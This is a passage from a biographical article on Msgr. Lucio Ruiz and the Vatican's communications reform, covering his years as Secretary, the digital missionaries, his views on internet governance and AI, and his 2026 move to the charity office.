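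The Holy See Press Office (2018) announced that Ruiz would run the department until a new prefect was appointed. He led it for more than three months, during which it became the Dicastery for Communication. Rome Reports (2018) considered the unification almost finished when Viganò left, but L'Osservatore Romano and three other bodies had yet to join. Ruiz's task was probably to keep the existing plan going, and no major new decision from these months stands out as his.

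In July Francis appointed Paolo Ruffini, an Italian journalist, as prefect. Ruffini was the first layman to head a dicastery. Ruiz remained secretary.

### Judgements in 2026

The reform came under scrutiny again in June 2026, when Leo XIV named Montserrat Alvarado, president of the American Catholic broadcaster EWTN News, to succeed Ruffini from 1 November. Charles Collins, who worked at Vatican Radio from 2001 to 2017, criticized the reform in Crux (2026). He thought the way the Vatican formed the department suggested cost-cutting, and that the reform had turned many non-Italian journalists into translators of Italian press releases. He quoted Altieri, who described the workforce as "demoralized".

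Collins also saw an advantage in the old system that the planners may have undervalued. A cardinal could choose how official to make a statement. A press office document was official, an article in L'Osservatore Romano carried some weight, and a remark to a Vatican Radio reporter was only a comment. Under the new system, everything seemed to come from the press office. Greg Burke, then the press office's director, had presented much the same change as a success in January 2018 because it kept everyone "on message".

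The Daily Compass, an Italian Catholic website, was even more negative. Its *Vatican Communications* (2026) called the results almost universally unsatisfactory and put communications at 45.5% of the Holy See's spending. That percentage is a misreading of the 2024 accounts, which show €45.5 million for communications, or 12% of spending on the Church's mission, excluding hospitals.

The strongest evidence in the reform's favour is the increase in the number of languages. Vatican Radio broadcast in 45 languages in 2015, when Vatican media had more staff. By the time Ruffini left on 31 October 2026, Vatican media were working in 58, according to InfoVaticana's *El Dicasterio para la Comunicación despide a Ruffini tras ocho años* (2026). But the newer total includes languages on the website, and publishing a few web articles in a language takes much less work than producing a daily radio programme.

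The parts may also not fit together well. In *The changing face of Vatican communications*, Dulle (2026) called the department a "Frankenstein" of different organisations. Lovett, who in 2015 had wanted a central translation department, was kinder but also thought there was work left to do. In *What does it mean for the Vatican to have a new Head*, written for Rome Reports, Lovett (2026) reported expectations that Alvarado would better coordinate the department's resources and its more than 500 staff.

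## Secretary from 2018 to 2026, and his views on technology

Ruiz was Secretary under Paolo Ruffini from July 2018 until he moved to the charity office on 1 September 2026. During these years he spoke for the department's technical projects, worked with Catholics who preach on social media, and represented the Holy See at conferences on the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the information about this work comes from his own speeches and interviews, so his aims are much clearer than the results.

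### Computers, television and archives

In May 2019 Vatican News interviewed Ruiz about *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) on the environment. The interview, which Catholic Outlook reposted as *Msgr. Ruiz* (2019), is mostly about the pope's ideas, but Ruiz also gave figures for the merged department's new shared computer system.

He said it used 30% less energy than the old one. Part of the saving came from having fewer machines. The engineers also put the air conditioning on a closed loop, so that it had less air to cool, and replaced black equipment cabinets with grey ones. He credited the grey cabinets with a 37% saving on lighting, presumably because a paler room needs fewer lamps.

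Ruiz put the total saving at 2,200 megawatt-hours "of CO2" a year, which confuses energy with carbon dioxide. If he meant electricity, his figures are fairly consistent. Italian electricity produced very roughly 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour at the time, so the saving would be about 650 tonnes a year, and he claimed 1,000 tonnes since the reform began. He didn't say who had measured the savings.

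The encyclical also warns against replacing human work with machines, and Ruiz admitted that technology would take over some of his employees' functions. He responded by assessing what each person could do, training them for the new system, and reorganising the work accordingly. He called this an "ethical and practical option", though he had few alternatives because the pope had already ruled out general dismissals.

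By 2026 Ruiz was talking more about television and archives. In Ruiz (2026), an Italian speech for the twentieth anniversary of an industry group, he said the Vatican had worked closely with the group since 2016. The published text calls the group "California Italia", probably a transcription error for HD Forum Italia, which promotes high-definition television and whose name would sound similar in Italian. The same text has "castello" (castle) where Ruiz must have said "dicastero" (dicastery).

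He argued that the technical quality of a broadcast is an ethical matter, because the way a camera shows an event is never neutral. A close-up can bring viewers nearer to a person but can also intrude, while a wide shot gives context but can make viewers feel distant. He wanted Vatican television to show a face or a religious gesture without turning it into a spectacle.

Ruiz also wanted people to be able to open and understand today's recordings in 10, 100 or even 1,000 years, so he recommended open file formats, which do not depend on one company's software, and good metadata, the labels that record what a file contains. A thousand years is optimistic for any digital file, but both measures are sensible for much shorter periods too.

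### The digital missionaries

The Vatican uses the term "digital missionary" for a Catholic who spreads the faith online. Some are priests and nuns, but many are laypeople with an Instagram account or a podcast. In a June 2024 radio interview for Catholic Review's *Monseñor Lucio Ruiz nos platica sobre la evangelización digital*, Ruiz said his department must always think about how to bring the pope's words, tenderness and presence "to the last corner of humanity".

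A missionary with a few thousand followers can answer their questions, so the missionaries could provide online the personal contact that Ruiz had kept off vatican.va. Ruiz didn't make this connection himself, but his views on the missionaries and the website are compatible.

The largest event for digital missionaries and influencers in Ruiz's time as secretary was their first Jubilee, on 28 and 29 July 2025. It was part of the 2025 Jubilee, a holy year in which Catholics make pilgrimages to Rome and the Vatican held separate celebrations for different groups. The Dicastery for Evangelization promoted the event in collaboration with Ruiz's department, according to *Catholic Digital Missionaries and Influencers share hope at Jubilee event*, a Vatican News report published in Today's Catholic. The first day had talks and workshops. On the second, the participants walked to St Peter's Basilica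 for Mass, and the event ended with a festival in a Roman square.

Before the event, Ruiz gave several webinars to encourage people to come. He attended the opening, where Ruffini gave the welcoming address. He told the Italian news agency ANSA that there would be participants from Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Lebanon, Burkina Faso and Kenya. The ANSA article, which appeared in Argentina as La Nación's *Vaticano*, included a forecast of more than 1,000 participants. Vatican News reported "hundreds" at the event, which could still mean close to 1,000.

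Exaudi's *Reliving the Jubilee of Digital Missionaries* reports that Ruiz later described two aims of the jubilee in a talk organised by communicators from Schoenstatt, a Catholic movement. The first was for the missionaries to feel that they were not alone and that the Church recognised their work as part of its mission. The second was for the rest of the Church to discover this work, which he called a new chapter in its missionary history.

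Ruiz mostly quoted other speakers in the talk, but he made his own argument about unity. He said that a missionary could win a discussion and still harm the Gospel by breaking communion, the bond among members of the Church, because the Church as a whole evangelises and each individual takes part in that work. Influencers therefore needed to stay united with their pastors, their local communities and one another.

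This is a reasonable concern about people who can have larger audiences than a bishop and may gain followers by picking fights. But a call for unity can also discourage fair criticism of Church leaders, and Exaudi's account includes no guidance from Ruiz on how to tell such criticism from picking fights. Ruiz told ANSA that the Church could not put influencers in a cage to keep them from facing reality. He wanted it to train and accompany them, particularly since many had already been online for ten or fifteen years.

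Ruiz also passed on three requests from Pope Leo XIV: to look for Christ in people who suffer, to "repair the nets", and to feel loved and be grateful. He interpreted the first to mean that the measure of the work was the real people behind the screens, not the algorithms, and the second to mean mending what was broken in society and online.

### Online ministry and meeting in person

A common worry is that online ministry will replace meeting in person. This matters a great deal to Catholics because they cannot receive communion or make a sacramental confession online. If a video about the Mass persuades someone to stay at home, it is no substitute for attending, even if the video is very good.

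Ruiz told ANSA it was a mistake to set the real world against the virtual one. "We shouldn't explain to people in love", he said, that a kiss and a hug are more beautiful than a monitor. His point was that everybody already knows physical presence is better, but couples who are apart still call each other. He accepted that going online involved risks, but thought living and loving always did. He didn't think the Church could retreat from a culture in which so many people spend their time, because the Gospel asks Christians to be in the world.

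The comparison works well for people who would otherwise have no contact with the Church, such as those living far from a parish, but less well for those who have a choice. Couples usually want to meet, whereas a person with a weak attachment to a parish may be happy to watch from home. To answer the objection fully, Ruiz would need evidence on how many followers of digital missionaries later join a local community and how many parishioners drift away.

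Ruiz thought screens could do harm. In 2019 he summarised Francis's view that communication through screens had made relationships less personal, partly because people can now drop one another at will. He added that before complaining that their children are always on a device, parents should ask how much time they spend with them, and whether it is really "quality time".

### Dialogue and neutrality

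Ruiz's interest in the digital divide dated back to RIIAL, and he returned to it soon after his appointment as Secretary. In August 2015 he told Vatican Radio that for Francis the fundamental point was dialogue between people, and that the pope wanted technology to make real dialogue easier. Ruiz himself argued that the Church had always used the main cultural developments of its time to pass on the Gospel, so it should not fear new ways of saying the same thing. He said the challenge was to understand digital culture in a way that also bridged the divide.

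This assumes that the message stays the same when the medium changes. The 2019 interview complicates that assumption, because Ruiz said Francis did not see technology as "something neutral". He said the pope saw it as a gift from God and a product of human creativity, which people had a responsibility to develop. But a tool invented for a good purpose could also cause environmental, social and economic harm.

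That explanation is weaker than it sounds, because people usually point out that a hammer can build a house or break a window to show that tools are neutral and only their use matters. He then made a better point, that governments and companies often judge technology by its economic results alone and so neglect its effects on communities and on people's spiritual lives. In his encyclical, Francis goes further and argues that technological products shape the way people live.

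An undated Italian text from the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross, apparently by Ruiz, comes closer to that stronger view. It argues that communication cannot be separated from its tools, and that every medium, from speech to the newest technology, shapes the messages it carries. It says digital systems have changed how people think, feel and relate to others and to God, so the task is to find out how far people and their communities have changed. If Ruiz wrote it, its argument against neutrality is better than the one he gave in the interview.

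It would also mean that moving the Gospel online is harder than finding new ways to say the same thing. A short video that has to hold a viewer's attention favours some parts of Christian teaching over others. His work training digital missionaries could be a practical response to this problem, although he didn't present it in those terms.

In 2019 Ruiz was enthusiastic about the benefits of technology. He called it missionary in character and said it gave the pope's messages "an infinitely greater range" than other methods. It allowed the Church to reach people on the "peripheries", a favourite word of Francis's for those who are far away or excluded, though this is true only of people who have an internet connection.

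### Governing the internet

Ruiz spoke in the digital rights session at the Internet Governance Forum on 28 November 2022. He returned on 25 June 2025, when the forum was in Norway, and journalists from Bosnia and Burundi interviewed him on stage. Digital Watch (2025) published a transcript, which contains his fullest comments on how the internet should be governed.

One of the journalists asked how religious communities could help restore trust online. Ruiz answered that values do not begin on the internet. He thought people treat one another badly there because of problems in families, schools and daily life, and that trying to solve these problems through technology alone was the wrong path. Education and "real presence", he said, had to come before promoting good values online.

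His answer has some merit, but it underrates the effect of the websites themselves. If a platform shows angry posts to more people because those posts attract more clicks, even users from loving families will see a lot of anger. This is one reason to think technology isn't neutral, so his answer is slightly at odds with the view he had attributed to Francis in 2019.

He also wanted rules. In his view, a good model of governance would include families, schools, academics and the rest of society, and would have enough authority to help weaker people who cannot defend themselves alone. He dismissed the idea of "just a council to talk good things". The Internet Governance Forum has no power to make binding decisions, so his criticism could apply to his hosts, whether or not he intended this.

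Ruiz believed that if every part of society took part, there would be no more control than necessary. This seems too optimistic, because a broad majority can still agree to silence an unpopular minority. Courts and legal rights exist partly to prevent that, and he mentioned neither. He also didn't say who would hold the authority, which is probably the hardest question in internet governance.

Another question was how religious voices could take part without getting drawn into party politics, but Ruiz talked about how the Church could help young people. He was speaking in English and later apologised for having too many notes, so he may simply have answered the wrong question.

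Ruiz said that, for the first time in history, one person could reach the whole world in a second and move millions of people. He thought society had a duty to understand and train influencers, and that they had a duty to study a subject before speaking about it. He acknowledged that people trusted them, but told them, "You are not the truth." He also criticised the Church for sometimes speaking in a parallel language that nobody else could follow.

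The journalist from Burundi asked what technology could do for parishes in poor countries. Ruiz replied that communities in Africa and Latin America had done a great deal with very simple technology because they had a strong sense of purpose. This was RIIAL's old approach. He gave no example, and purpose cannot make up for having no connection at all, but his answer usefully counters the idea that a parish needs expensive equipment to begin.

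### Artificial intelligence

In 2024 Ruiz took part in a conference on AI in communication organised by Italy's embassy to the Holy See, the Italian Foreign Ministry reported. On 27 June 2024 he also helped to open a similar conference in the Vatican. According to *The algorithm at the service of humankind* (Raviart and Merlo, 2024), he said Francis's statements on AI showed the Church's "intuition" in accompanying humanity through cultural change, and compared them with the first Vatican printing press, Vatican Radio and vatican.va.

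Vatican Radio is a good example because it opened in 1931, only about a decade after regular public broadcasting began. The other two examples are less exact. Ruiz dated the Vatican press to 500 years ago, shortly after Gutenberg, but the Vatican founded it in 1587, well over a century after Gutenberg's Bible. He dated the website to 1994, the year of the first plans rather than the launch.

All three are also cases of the Church using an invention to publish its message. Francis's interventions on AI were largely about its ethics and risks, and an institution that adopts a tool quickly isn't necessarily a good judge of it. Ruiz had little time to develop the comparison, since the Holy See Press Office's programme allotted fifteen minutes in total to him, Ruffini and a third speaker.

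In Norway a year later, he spoke about AI's effect on young people. In his experience, large technological changes led them to ask about the meaning of life and of their own existence. He wanted the Church to offer places where they could discuss this and hear ideas they did not already share. He added that adults often say they have no time to listen, so young people have to build their own world alone. He also thought that no one could understand AI through a single discipline, and that specialists who worked separately would not help anyone.

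Ruiz's most detailed statement on AI is in the 2026 speech in Italian. He listed jobs that AI could do for a media organisation, including transcription, translation, searching, cataloguing archives and making content more accessible. On who should guide the work, check it and answer for it, he used an English slogan, "AI assisted, human led". A machine could speed up the work and make suggestions, but a person had to exercise judgement and take responsibility. He believed that communication depends on trust between people, and that nobody can delegate trust to an algorithm.

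Few editors would disagree with the principle, but it is hard to apply. The Vatican's media work in dozens of languages, and checking a machine translation properly requires someone who knows both languages and has time to read it. Careful checking uses up much of the time the machine has saved, but without it the human is in charge mostly in name. The speech doesn't specify how much checking he had in mind, or which tasks the Vatican should never give to a machine.

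Ruiz said that deepfakes, realistic images, voices or videos fabricated with AI, were already a reality for news organisations and public institutions. He called work on C2PA an integral part of the department's projects. C2PA is a technical standard for attaching to a file a signed record of its origin and edits.

This could help a broadcaster confirm that a video of the pope came from the Vatican. It cannot stop anyone from making a fake without the Vatican's signature, and most viewers will probably never check for the signature. Some websites also strip such records from uploaded files. The standard is therefore likely to be more useful to journalists and archivists than to someone who receives a clip from a friend.

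### The move to the charity office

Pope Leo appointed Ruiz to the Dicastery for the Service of Charity on 30 June 2026. The department is also known as the Apostolic Almonry. An almoner is an official who gives money to the poor on someone else's behalf. Ruiz kept the same rank but had no known professional experience in his new field, though he had long been interested in people without access to technology.

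His new prefect is Luis Marín de San Martín, a Spanish bishop and, like Pope Leo, an Augustinian. Leo had named him on 12 March to replace Cardinal Konrad Krajewski, who had held the post since 2013, according to Aleteia's *Pope chooses fellow Augustinian to oversee his charity work* (2026). Marín was previously undersecretary of the Synod, which organises worldwide meetings of bishops. He and Ruiz had probably met before, because Ruiz quoted a "Msgr. Luis de San Martín" among the speakers at the 2025 Jubilee.

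The Holy See Press Office announced on the same day that Massimo Ralli, already an official of the charity department, would become the department's under-secretary. Ruiz and Marín were both newcomers, so Ralli's knowledge of the office was probably valuable. The notice gives no reason for Ruiz's transfer. Cardiel notes that Leo was changing the second-ranking officials in departments whose heads he had appointed earlier in the year. This suggests that the move had at least as much to do with the charity office as with Ruiz's record in communications.

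In a farewell greeting, Ruiz told his staff that he was "completely happy" to follow the Lord wherever he was called. In the Spanish version in El Litoral, he added that he felt the "paternidad" (fatherhood) of a project already begun and carried out, and that this feeling never fades. Exaudi's *Pope Leo XIV Renews Leadership in Development and Charity* (2026) translates the word as "responsibility", which loses the suggestion of affection and of a part in creating the project. It would be unfair, though, to read the greeting as a claim to sole credit.

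The notice of his transfer did not name a new Secretary for Communication. Montserrat Alvarado took office as the new prefect two months after Ruiz left. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026), she was born in Mexico City and held senior positions at the Becket Fund for Religious Liberty, an American legal organisation, before joining EWTN News in 2023. McLellan (2026), in *The Vatican communications revolution gets underway*, reported that people saw her appointment as an attempt to bring in American management methods and make the department's leadership less Italian.
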